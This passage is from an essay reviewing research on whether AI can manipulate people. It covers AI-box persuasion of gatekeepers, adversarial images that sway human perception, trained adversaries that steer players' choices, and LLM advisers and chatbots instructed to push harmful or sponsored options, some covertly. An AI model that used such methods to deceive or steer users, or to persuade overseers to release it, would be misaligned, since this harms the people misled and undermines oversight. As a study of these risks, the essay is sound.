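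A believer can reply that the analogy assumes its conclusion. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, people all run much the same operating system, and their differences are more like differences in settings and stored files. Attackers on real networks can also work out what an unfamiliar machine is running by sending it harmless requests and studying the replies. A persuader could probe a person the same way in conversation. This reply is convincing for persuasion that can adapt to responses, but much less so for precise control of behaviour. Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating chosen neurons, but they had to make the neurons sensitive to light and then shine light on the brain. Believers also cite images with small alterations that make a vision program detect something that isn't there, and suggest that similar hidden inputs may work on people.

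Others defend the idea of superhuman persuasion by defining it more broadly. One participant in these discussions thought for a year and a half that the idea made no sense, until a friend pointed out that it included blackmail, bribery and deception. An AI that could discover people's secrets or pay them large sums could certainly influence many of them through a text channel. But someone who takes a bribe has been given a reason, if not always a good one, so we can explain their choice without a theory of hidden mental flaws. Yudkowsky's rules exclude real bribes for this reason.

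People also differ in what it takes to persuade them. In 2025 a user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, opened a market on whether other users could persuade him to settle it as "yes", and promised to try very hard to settle it as "no". He thought he had about an 80% chance of holding out. He gave in a month later, after users pledged about $4,000 to charity and one of them lobbied him daily, then met him in person. A critic told him that his price was very low and nobody the critic knew would have yielded to the same offers.

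One more answer abandons the claim that everyone is vulnerable. A reader of pinkgothic's log was sure that he would have kept the AI in its box, but thought that somebody else would let it out, and that an AI with enough people to talk to needs to persuade only one. For anyone worried about safety, this may be the most important point in the debate. It could be true even if most people were immune.

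Whether people share a weakness still affects which defences would work. Suppose that a persuader succeeds with 60% of gatekeepers, which was Yudkowsky's rate, and that their responses are independent. If any one of five gatekeepers can release the AI, the chance that it gets out is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If all five have to agree, the chance falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Requiring agreement is a good defence against a persuader who has to find a different exploit for each member. It would be almost useless against a method that works on 98% of people, because all five would agree about 90% of the time. The members' responses might not be independent, since an AI could turn them against each other. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a variant of his game, but said that he didn't have time to play it.

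## Altered images that change what people see

Visual illusions are the clearest candidates for a single, fixed input that exploits a weakness people share. Psychologists have studied the Müller-Lyer illusion in thousands of experiments since 1889. It shows two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. The fins fold back along one line, like arrowheads, and splay outward from the other, which makes the second line look longer. Everyone gets the same drawing, and it gives no good reason to think the lines differ in length.

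Measuring the lines doesn't make the illusion go away. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that vision works largely independently of what the viewer knows. But as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman noted, once people have measured the lines, they believe the measurement, even though one line still looks longer.

### Does everyone see the illusion?

*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) recounts a long dispute among psychologists over whether the Müller-Lyer illusion is universal. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues showed versions of the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. The illusion was strong among students in Evanston, Illinois, weaker in many other places, and apparently absent among the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa. Segall suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to see the fins as the corners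 of walls. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and two colleagues made this their leading example of how psychology relies too heavily on "WEIRD" people, those from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. If Segall's explanation is right, the best-known illusion depends on a habit that people learn only in some cultures.

Amir and Firestone think the carpentry explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is almost certainly wrong. Other animals see the illusion too. Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure, and the fish swam to the line that looks longer to people. In studies that reported results for individual animals, every parakeet, pigeon and capuchin monkey behaved as though it saw the illusion. Some of these animals lived near buildings, but flies also respond to the figure, and carpentry can hardly explain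 that. The illusion also occurs without straight lines, in senses other than sight, and in people who were blind from birth until surgeons restored their sight.

The cross-cultural evidence was also less consistent than later writers suggested. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that the illusion was strongest among the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungles of India. They were more susceptible than his English participants, the opposite of what the carpentry theory predicts.

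This is a strong case against culture creating the illusion, but a weaker one against culture changing its strength. All the Murray Islanders Rivers tested saw the illusion, though less strongly than English adults did. Comparisons of city dwellers with rural Namibians have also found large differences on some other illusions. The Müller-Lyer figure probably skews nearly everyone's judgment of length in the same direction, but by different amounts.

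### How to make a picture that a machine misreads

People discovered the classic illusions by noticing them, but they can search systematically for something similar in machines. The search produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make a model err.

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the brightness values of a picture's pixels and gives a probability for each label it knows. Suppose an attacker wants it to label a photograph of a cat as a dog. The attacker calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability of "dog", nudges every pixel in whichever direction raises that probability, and repeats the process many times. A limit, ε, stops any pixel from straying far from its original value on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In symbols, if *X* is the original picture, the attacker looks for the altered picture *X*′ that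 minimises

−log P(dog | *X*′), with |*X*′ᵢ − *X*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

The network may then confidently answer "dog", although a person sees the same cat with at most a little noise.

This calculation requires access to the network's inner workings, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. But adversarial examples often also fool networks that the attacker has never examined. They do so more often if the attacker optimises them against several networks at once, presumably because an alteration that fools all of them can't depend on the quirks of any one. Such alterations might therefore fool people too.

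### Showing the pictures to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, optimised changes to pictures to fool ten computer vision networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that blurred the outer parts of each picture, as the human eye does. The altered pictures fooled two other networks, which had not been used to make them, between 57% and 89% of the time.

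Then 38 people viewed the pictures. Each appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and the viewer pressed a button for one of two labels, such as cat or dog. The alterations were large enough to notice (ε = 32), but people generally still gave the right label when they had unlimited time. As a control, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its strength the same but broke its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes with the aligned version than with the upside-down one.

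In another condition, neither label was right. Viewers might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered toward "dog", and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the intended label more often than chance, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see.

Elsayed and colleagues also counted how many people did worse. Viewers could take part with up to three pairs of labels, and in 61 of the 91 resulting tests they were less accurate with the aligned alteration than with the inverted one. Someone completely insensitive to the alteration would still do worse about half the time by luck. If *x* is the share of people who are sensitive, and all of them did worse, then

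*x* + (1 − *x*)/2 = 61/91, so *x* ≈ 0.34.

Some sensitive people may also have shown no effect by chance, so the true share could be higher, perhaps everyone. The count is therefore compatible with a weakness that everyone shares and with one that only a minority has.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people pictures that look like abstract patterns to humans but that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. In the first experiment, 200 people guessed which of two labels the network had given each picture. They were right 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone called this agreement "surprisingly universal".

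The 98% counts anyone who beat chance, however narrowly. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed how misleading such a figure can be. In a harder version of the task, people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 pictures, and about nine in ten of them counted as agreeing with the machine. But matching it on two pictures was enough to count, and by that rule 45% of a blindfolded group would have counted too. On average, people matched the machine on only about 10% of pictures, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on a majority.

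Much of the agreement came from a few pictures that resembled their labels, such as one of a chain-link fence. Accuracy fell to 28.5%, against 25% by chance, when Dujmović and colleagues offered alternatives with similar shapes and colours, such as a lighter, a missile or a table lamp for a picture a machine had labelled a volcano. People evidently share many associations between patterns and objects. But most participants in these experiments were trying to work out what had fooled a machine, which a person can do without being fooled.

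### Taking as long as you like

The 2018 experiment did not show whether the effect depended on a hurried glimpse. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller. They altered one copy of a photograph, say of an omelette, toward "cat" and another copy toward "truck". Both copies stayed on the screen until the viewer decided which looked more like a cat.

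*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, since neither did. But in an experiment with 389 people, choices leaned toward the picture the researchers intended. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose that picture 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The human bias grew with larger alterations and averaged between 5 and 7 percentage points above chance across all four sizes, from 2 to 16 levels.

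Viewers gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so they weren't simply choosing the clearer picture. Some altered pictures also influenced groups of people with no members in common. This is direct evidence that the effect transfers from one group to another, but not that it transfers from each person to the next.

Like the averages in persuasion trials, this 52% could come from a small minority. If 4% of people followed the alteration every time and the rest guessed, the average would also be 52% (0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52). Researchers can check this more easily with pictures than with arguments, because one person can judge hundreds of pictures in a session.

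An effect this weak would be almost useless for controlling one particular person, but it could matter to someone who has a very large audience and doesn't care which individuals respond. Over 10,000 choices, a 52% rate means about 5,200 for the intended picture and 4,800 for the other.

### Networks that find much stronger alterations

Perhaps the effect was small because the networks were poor guides to human vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this using networks with adversarial training, in which a program alters each picture to fool the network and the network learns to give the right label anyway. The network becomes less sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attacker has to make changes that people are more likely to recognise.

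The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine kinds of animal. When the researchers only tried to stop people from recognizing the original animal, about 90% of answers no longer named it. When they tried to make people see a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size guided by an ordinary network had almost no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect didn't depend on a very brief glimpse. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people named the intended animal 55% of the time.

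These alterations are small in a different sense from those in the omelette experiment. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to a picture, not the change to each pixel. If *d*ᵢ is the change to each of the 150,528 brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, their limit was

√(Σ*d*ᵢ²) ≤ 30.

The typical change (the root mean square) can then be as large as 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 levels out of 255, which is ten times the smallest alteration in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by much more, about 130 on the same measure.

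Viewers who see a different object in an altered picture may not be mistaken, because the picture may have become partly a picture of that object. If someone paints faint but recognisable dog features over a crab, a viewer has some reason to answer "dog". Elsayed and colleagues had a reply to this objection, because people with plenty of time generally still saw the original object in their pictures. The objection is harder to dismiss here, where the effect is much stronger and survives longer viewing. Some of these alterations may be more like drawings made with very few strokes than like secret commands to the brain.

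The 60% could mean that six in ten pictures change the category everyone perceives, or that each picture does so for six in ten people. Gaziv and colleagues call the short routes from one perceived category to another "wormholes", and they say it is an open question which ones all humans share and which are particular to individuals.

### Pictures made to divide two people

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, made pictures that people read differently from one another. They guided an image generator toward handwritten digits that were ambiguous to neural networks, for example digits that one network classified as a 3 and another as a 7. Then 246 people identified the digits in about 20,000 of these pictures.

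The researchers next trained networks to predict the answers. Training on everyone's answers raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Further training on each person's answers separately added about 5 more and improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 people. So even on pictures designed to cause disagreement, much of what the networks learned applied to people in general. People also had consistent habits of their own, which the extra 5 points probably understate because the networks had only a few hundred answers from each person to learn from.

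In the last stage, 18 new participants each judged 500 pictures, and the researchers fitted a network to each person's judgments. They then grouped the participants into 18 overlapping pairs and made about 180 pictures for each pair. For example, they might design a picture to look like a 3 to one member and a 7 to the other. The pair counted as divided if one member chose 3 and the other chose 7, regardless of who chose which. Pairs divided only about 3 percentage points more often on these pictures than on pictures not fitted to them. But when they did divide, they did so in the intended direction about 12 points more often.

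These pictures are weak individual exploits. The same procedure produced them for every pair, so it is also a first step toward an adaptive method, though it falls short of working on nearly everyone. The room for tailoring was also limited. The networks fitted to individuals did better than the general one mainly on the most ambiguous pictures, and even detailed knowledge of two people's habits will not make one of them read a clearly written 3 as a 7.

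Digits have right answers, which may make people look more alike than they are. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) also studied tastes and impressions, using data from about 20,000 people. When judging faces, people differed in how much weight they gave various features, but seldom in whether a feature raised or lowered their ratings. Among 2,501 people who rated attractiveness, only 1.6% had preferences that went against the general pattern overall. People differed more about art. Most raters had the same preference between abstract and figurative art, but 28% had the opposite preference.

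Editing a painting to please the majority on this dimension may put off more than a quarter of its viewers. The same edit might do better with other people, because the minority who disagreed was much smaller when a different group rated the same artworks. A fixed edit to a face is more likely to move nearly everyone in the same direction, though it may move some of them very little.

### From misread pictures to manipulated people

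Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the 2018 experiment and the omelette study, draws a much broader lesson in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. One of his biggest fears about AI is that it will let people be manipulated in targeted ways. An attacker can make a vision network classify an image as almost anything by altering it slightly, and these alterations also affect the human brain to some degree. He infers that stronger manipulations of the same kind may work on people, and that we should worry about "manipulative superstimuli".

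During the talk, he showed the audience a pair of pictures with the smallest alteration and asked which looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the intended picture, which would be a 60 to 40 split. That effect is much larger than the experiments found for alterations of this size, and people in the audience may have influenced each other because they could see each other's hands.

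His inference has some merit. Many people would have been wrongly confident that changing a few pixel values by 2 levels couldn't influence them. The researchers found the effect without any access to the viewers' brains. People can also be influenced more than the 52% figure suggests, since Gaziv and colleagues obtained far stronger effects with better models of human vision, though they also altered the images more. Someone with a good enough model of how people form beliefs might likewise find weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

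Sohl-Dickstein fears a system that would generate video, audio and text for his particular brain, based on his history of online activity, and he thinks he couldn't resist it. That would be an individual exploit, or the product of an adaptive method, whereas the altered photographs in the experiments worked on strangers about whom the researchers knew nothing. The closest test of his scenario is by Wei and colleagues, who fitted pictures to particular people and found modest gains.

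The method also requires a model of the human response that the attacker wants to change. For images, attackers can use vision networks trained on huge collections of labelled photographs, the best of which imitate human object recognition quite closely. An attacker can use such a network to test thousands of times whether a change makes a picture more dog-like. To change someone's mind about immigration in the same way, the attacker would need an equally good model of how that person responds to arguments, and the image studies are not evidence that one exists.

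Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still considered it an open question whether alterations could target impressions like trustworthiness.

Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing decisions in *Visual Persuasion*. They used AI to edit pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. An AI judge compared versions of each picture, and its comments guided further edits until they stopped helping. The edits could change the lighting, background or framing, but had to keep the product or person recognisably the same. The researchers optimised the pictures for AI judges, but the edited pictures also shifted people's choices in experiments with 154 participants.

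This counts as an exploit, because better lighting in a photograph is no reason to prefer a house or hire a candidate. It is also evidence that a method developed on machines can transfer to human decisions as well as to labels. But the edits are visible, human photographers have long used similar ones, and the shift is only an average.

### Why a belief is harder to move than a label

When two omelettes are almost identical, nothing else favours either one, so even a very weak influence from the alteration can change the choice. People usually have reasons for their beliefs and decisions, and a new influence has to compete with them. Suppose a person's choice depends on their initial leaning plus normally distributed random variation with a standard deviation of 1. An influence that raises the chance of choosing an option from 50% to 52% then has a strength of about 0.05. If the person would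 otherwise choose the option only 5% of the time, the same influence raises this to about 5.5%. The real numbers will depend on the person and the decision, but someone undecided between two similar hotels is much easier to influence than someone with a settled view.

Viewers in these experiments labeled each picture within seconds and moved on. A persuader usually also needs a belief to last through second thoughts, contrary evidence and conversations with other people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to differ in length, but people stop believing that they differ once they measure them. Checking is far from complete protection, though, because measurement can't settle many political and moral questions, and some decisions become irreversible before anyone thinks to check.

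People who perceive the same thing can still make different decisions because they want different things. If an altered photograph made a politician look trustworthy to every voter, some would still vote against her because of her tax policy. A persuader who needs a particular decision has to deal with both what people perceive and what they want.

However, an attacker who uses a still picture can't change it in response to the viewer's doubts once it is on the screen. Even Wei and colleagues adjusted their pictures only once, between two rounds of testing. A program that exploits how people learn and choose can adjust after every response.

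## Programs trained to steer people's choices

People who repeatedly make the same kind of choice learn from the results, so anyone who controls the results has some control over what they learn. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to use this control on people in three simple computer games. They took the idea from adversarial images, but unlike a still image, their programs responded to the player's moves in two of the games.

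### Practising on an imitation

A program could learn to steer people by trial and error, but it would need an enormous number of attempts, and people play slowly. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore had their programs practise on an imitation of human players.

They began with records of people playing each game without an adversary, and trained a small neural network to predict their moves. For one of the games, they used records that other researchers had already published. After every turn, the network takes in the player's move, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen. It updates an internal summary of the game so far and gives a probability for each possible next move. Training minimises

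*L* = −Σₙ Σₜ log π(*a*ₙₜ),

where *a*ₙₜ is the move that player *n* made on turn *t*, and π(*a*ₙₜ) is the probability the network had given to that move. *L* is small when the network expected what people actually did.

The researchers then froze this imitation network and set a second program, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary chose which rewards or pictures the network received, and scored points when the network behaved as the researchers wanted. Over many simulated games, it learned which choices led to the highest final score, including choices that raised the score only later.

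After this practice, the adversary played new people. In two of the games, the imitation network kept running and summarized the person's real moves, and the adversary used that summary to choose what to do next.

### Two squares with equal rewards

In one game, the player repeatedly picks one of two squares on a screen, then sees a smiley face if she has won a cent or a sad face if she hasn't. Before each turn, the adversary decides whether each square holds a reward, but the player sees the result only for the square she picks. The adversary's goal is to make her pick one particular square, the target, as often as possible.

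Steering players to the target would be easy if the adversary could put all the rewards there, so the rules require each square to carry exactly 25 rewards over the game. The 157 new players picked the target 70% of the time, whereas a player with no preference would pick it 50% of the time.

In simulated games, the adversary tends to start by rewarding the target square several times in a row. Once the player has settled on that square, the adversary puts rewards on the other one, where she is unlikely to find them. It now rewards the target only occasionally, which is enough to keep her there and saves rewards for later. If she strays, it rewards the target more often for a while.

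The adversary's tactics also depend on the player. Some simulated players tended to alternate between the target square and the other one. After trying the other square and winning nothing, they usually returned to the target on the next turn. The adversary put a reward on the other square for that turn, which used up the reward without the player seeing it.

The two squares carry equal rewards, but the adversary can steer a player toward either one by making it look better. It seems fair to call this an exploit, even though a player who has won more often on the target has some reason to prefer it. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to trust a sample of results that the adversary selected.

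### How much the players differed

The 70% is a share of choices, not of players, so it could come from a mild influence on everyone or a strong one on a minority. Dezfouli and colleagues plot each player as a dot but give no figure for how much players varied.

A competition that used the same game provides better evidence. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited researchers to submit methods for allocating the 25 rewards per side over 100 turns. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the winner, a program called RaCaS. Its designers wrote it by hand, guessing that people enjoy working out a pattern. RaCaS rewards every second pick of the target, then every third, then every fourth and fifth. If the player tries the other square, the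 pattern stops until she commits to the target again.

The 262 people who played against RaCaS picked the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure for the trained adversary. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that this average lies 1.16 standard deviations above 50%, which gives the spread between players:

19.8 / 1.16 ≈ 17 percentage points.

Luck alone would produce much less variation between players. If every player had a fixed 70% chance of picking the target on each of 100 turns, their totals would have a standard deviation of only √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 5 points. Some people were evidently much more likely to pick the target than others.

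If the players' totals were roughly bell-shaped, about 88% of them picked the target more than half the time. Some would have done so anyway. With the same correction for luck as in the 2018 picture experiment, the share *x* of players whom the program influenced follows from

*x* + (1 − *x*)/2 = 0.88, so *x* ≈ 0.76.

RaCaS probably influenced at least three-quarters of the people who played it, since it may also have influenced some players who still finished below 50%. That makes it a good candidate for an adaptive shared exploit, but a mild one, because the average player still picked the other square three times in ten.

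Each person played only once, so nobody knows whether the players who resisted would do so again. Some may have resisted only because they happened to try the other square at the right moment and then kept exploring. Players who resisted by dividing their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else, a difference of about three cents.

### Steering without watching the player

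In the go/no-go game, the player sees 350 pictures, one after another. She has to press the space bar for a common picture, such as an orange circle, and not press it for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. Nine in ten pictures require a press, so pressing becomes a habit. The adversary can change only the order of the pictures, and it receives no information about the player's responses.

The 139 people who played against the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the pictures came in random order. The adversary placed more of the rare pictures toward the end, when people are more likely to make mistakes. It couldn't put them all there, presumably because seeing many rare pictures close together would have made players more careful.

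This is close to a fixed exploit, because everyone got the same treatment. The exact sequence varied, since the adversary chose each picture partly at random. It is also a clearer case of exploitation than the task with the two squares, because the order of the pictures gives people no reason to press the bar for a triangle.

The effect is small, though, at about two extra errors in 350 pictures, and the average doesn't show how many people made them. The researchers also left out anyone with 32 or more errors, a cut-off they had set to exclude roughly the worst quarter of players in their original data. Some of the people excluded were probably not paying attention, but others may have been the easiest to push into errors.

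These two games do not show that adapting to the player matters a great deal, because 20 extra percentage points in one and two extra errors in the other are not on the same scale. The competition allows a fairer comparison, because entrants could submit either a program that responded to the player or a fixed list of rewards that was the same for everyone. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, reports that the team's best fixed list led people to pick the target about 64% of the time, and that the winning fixed list did not do significantly better.

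A fixed list therefore achieved about 14 of the 20 points that RaCaS gained over chance. The other 6 points may not all come from adaptation, since RaCaS also relied more heavily on patterns. A better fixed list may well exist, since there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible ones. In this game, at least, a method that uses no information about the individual player can exploit much of the weakness.

### Building trust in order to use it

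The third game has ten rounds. In each round, a human investor receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and may send any number of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled amount to return. Dezfouli and colleagues gave the trustee's role to an adversary that could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

People generally invest more after a generous repayment, so a greedy trustee has to repay generously before it can profit from their trust. The adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It made especially large repayments to investors who began cautiously, to get them to invest more. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

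Confidence tricksters use the same approach. The investors acted reasonably, because a partner's record is usually a good guide to what the partner will do next. The adversary exploited this habit of judging partners by their record, which people could hardly give up without losing the benefits of cooperation.

Another adversary, trained with the same method, had the fairer goal of making both players' total earnings as equal as possible. If the investor sent 10 units, for instance, the experimenter tripled them to 30, and the adversary returned roughly a third, leaving each player with about 20. Over the whole game, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either the greedy or the random trustee.

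### Weaknesses that belong to a kind of learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the two-square game on a simple algorithm called Q-learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate *Q* of how well each square pays. After choosing a square and receiving a reward *r* (1 or 0), it updates that square's estimate:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*),

where α sets how quickly it learns. It then favours the square with the higher estimate. Many psychologists use this algorithm as a model of how people learn from rewards.

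The researchers then swapped the opponents. All the figures in the table come from simulations in which the adversaries played imitation networks.

| Adversary trained to steer | Target chosen by the imitation of people | Target chosen by the imitation of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Each adversary did well against the kind of learner it was trained on and badly against the other. The one trained for people gained 26.4 points over chance against simulated people, but only 5.2 against the Q-learning algorithm. Against real people it had not faced before, it still gained 20 points. In this game, people resemble each other far more than they resemble Q-learning. Their shared weakness does not come simply from learning by reward, because Q-learning also learns that way and was much less vulnerable to the same adversary.

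Dan and Loewenstein had found something similar in their own simulations. A fixed list of rewards built for Q-learning led the algorithm to choose the target 64% of the time. A list built for a different model of human choice did so only 53% of the time, slightly less than the 55% from a crude rule that puts all the target's rewards first and all the other square's rewards last. An attacker with the wrong model of the victim may therefore do worse than one who uses a common-sense rule.

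These comparisons show that, on average, what works on one group of people mostly works on another. Individuals within a group can still vary widely, as the players who faced RaCaS did.

### Advisers with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used conversation, rather than buttons and coloured shapes, to test whether a language model could steer people by giving them bad advice. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations. Some had to choose purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others had to decide how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that didn't exist, or one with a low starting price and an expensive subscription.

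Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The advisers all ran on GPT-4o. A neutral adviser was instructed to help. A manipulative one earned 100 points for moving the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and nothing for the good one. A second manipulative adviser had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

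People switched to a harmful purchase in 28.3% of cases with the neutral adviser, 61.4% with the manipulative adviser, and 59.6% with the manipulative adviser that also had the list of tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% and 62.3% instead of 61.4%, but the effect size it reports matches the figures used here.) On emotional problems, the rates were 12.8% with the neutral adviser and about 42% with either manipulative one.

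These rates are shares of cases, and each person contributed three, so they don't show how many people gave in. In the other 39% of purchases, the manipulative adviser didn't cause a harmful switch, though in some of them the person may have preferred a harmful option from the start.

Sabour and colleagues looked for traits that predicted who would switch. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful purchases, but the evidence was modest (*p* = 0.03). The evidence for unemployment and trust in AI was weaker still. With so many traits tested, one or two such results could easily be false positives. The researchers screened out people with physical or mental health conditions, for good ethical reasons, so we can't learn much from the trial about a vulnerable minority.

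Most surprisingly, the list of tactics made hardly any difference. A capable adviser with the wrong goal may lead people astray even without expertise in manipulation. But participants in the trial were choosing among nameless, invented products for an imaginary customer, so they had nothing to lose by following an adviser that most of them found helpful.

### Shoppers and sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied choices closer to real ones. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. The researchers had marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. They picked these books at random, so sponsored books were no better on average than the rest.

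Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top of the results, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. Others used a chatbot. When it listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% chose one. When it was instructed to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did.

So 38.8% of people talking to the persuasive chatbot still chose a book that it wasn't promoting. If the chatbot drove nobody away from sponsored books, the figures divide the shoppers into three groups:

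- 22.4% would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.
- 38.8% chose one because of the chatbot.
- 38.8% were not steered.

The persuasion rate is then 38.8/77.6, or 50%. Even if the chatbot put some people off, it can't have persuaded more than the 61.2% who ended up with a sponsored book, which is well short of nearly everyone.

When the researchers warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. When they instructed the chatbot to hide its persuasion, fewer shoppers (40.7%) chose a sponsored product, but only 14.6% reported noticing any bias, compared with 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot.

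Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no clear difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, because the shoppers it persuaded were as attached to their books as anyone else. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they can't have cared much which book they got. People are much easier to sway when the choice matters so little to them.

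The experiment used five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one chatbot's style. But each shopper made only one choice with one chatbot, so the result doesn't show that the shoppers were alike.

### Secrets that people had a reason to keep

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tested people who, unlike a shopper considering a recommendation, had a particular reason to resist. In her talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen describes games of deception with 16,000 participants. The players had secret information and an incentive not to share it if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen reports that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting it.

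The set-up resembles the AI-box game, in which the gatekeeper also wins by refusing, but it had thousands of players instead of a handful. However, a gatekeeper knows he is facing the AI player, whereas these players had to protect their secrets only if their partner was an AI. Someone who mistook the AI for a person might have talked freely without being persuaded of anything else. The weakness might therefore be in recognising an AI rather than in refusing one.

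Gausen doesn't give the share of people who gave up their secrets, so the AI systems may have outperformed humans even though most people kept quiet. Gausen does say that some people are easier to influence than others.

### From button presses to conversation

The chatbot in the book experiment and the adversary in the two-square game both made the alternatives look worse than they were. The adversary placed the other square's rewards where the player wouldn't see them. The chatbot attached warnings to unsponsored books or described them so briefly that they sounded dull. The chatbot's two tactics predicted shoppers' choices better than its praise for the sponsored books did, but the researchers didn't vary the tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices.

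This kind of steering depends on the program being the person's only source of information. In the two-square game, the player can learn about the squares only by picking them. Salvi and colleagues asked their shoppers not to look up the books online, and Sabour and colleagues used products that nobody could look up. Outside an experiment, a shopper can read reviews or ask a friend. How much this protects people will depend on whether they bother to check.

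It is less clear whether the training method carries over to chatbots. In both the adviser trial and the book experiment, the researchers gave general-purpose models written instructions, rather than training a chatbot over thousands of practice conversations with a simulated person to find what works best. A chatbot trained that way might steer people much more effectively, so these results don't establish an upper limit.

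But the imitation would have to be accurate. In the two-square game, the adversary had only four options on each turn: reward one square, the other, both or neither. The imitation network could also learn from hundreds of people who had already played. In a conversation, the number of possible next sentences is practically unlimited. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that an imitation trained on ordinary play becomes unreliable when an adversary pushes it into situations that ordinary players never reach. This is a serious problem for discovering entirely new ways of manipulating people, because there are no records of how people react to things they have never been told. A persuader could collect those reactions by trying its ideas on real people, but that is slow, and some of them would notice.

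Conversation also makes it harder to find out how alike people are. A hundred choices in a game give a fairly precise score for each player, but researchers can learn very little about a person from one choice of book. These conversation studies also can't show how much it helps to know the person. Sabour and colleagues gave the participant's personality scores to every adviser, including the neutral one, so they had no adviser without the scores for comparison.

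## The 2024 debate experiment and the value of knowing the listener

Before they worked on the book experiment, Salvi and Horta Ribeiro tested with colleagues whether personalisation makes a persuader more effective in short online debates (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). Some participants debated another person and others debated GPT-4, and nobody learned which until the end.

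### Ten minutes against an unknown opponent

The 900 participants, all living in the United States, first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation on a form. Each then saw a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. After that, they learned which side the researchers had randomly assigned them to argue. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated their agreement again.

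The opponent could see the participant's form in half of the debates between people and in half of those against GPT-4, which made four conditions with 150 debates in each. The researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. When it had the form, they told it to use the information "astutely" but never mention it.

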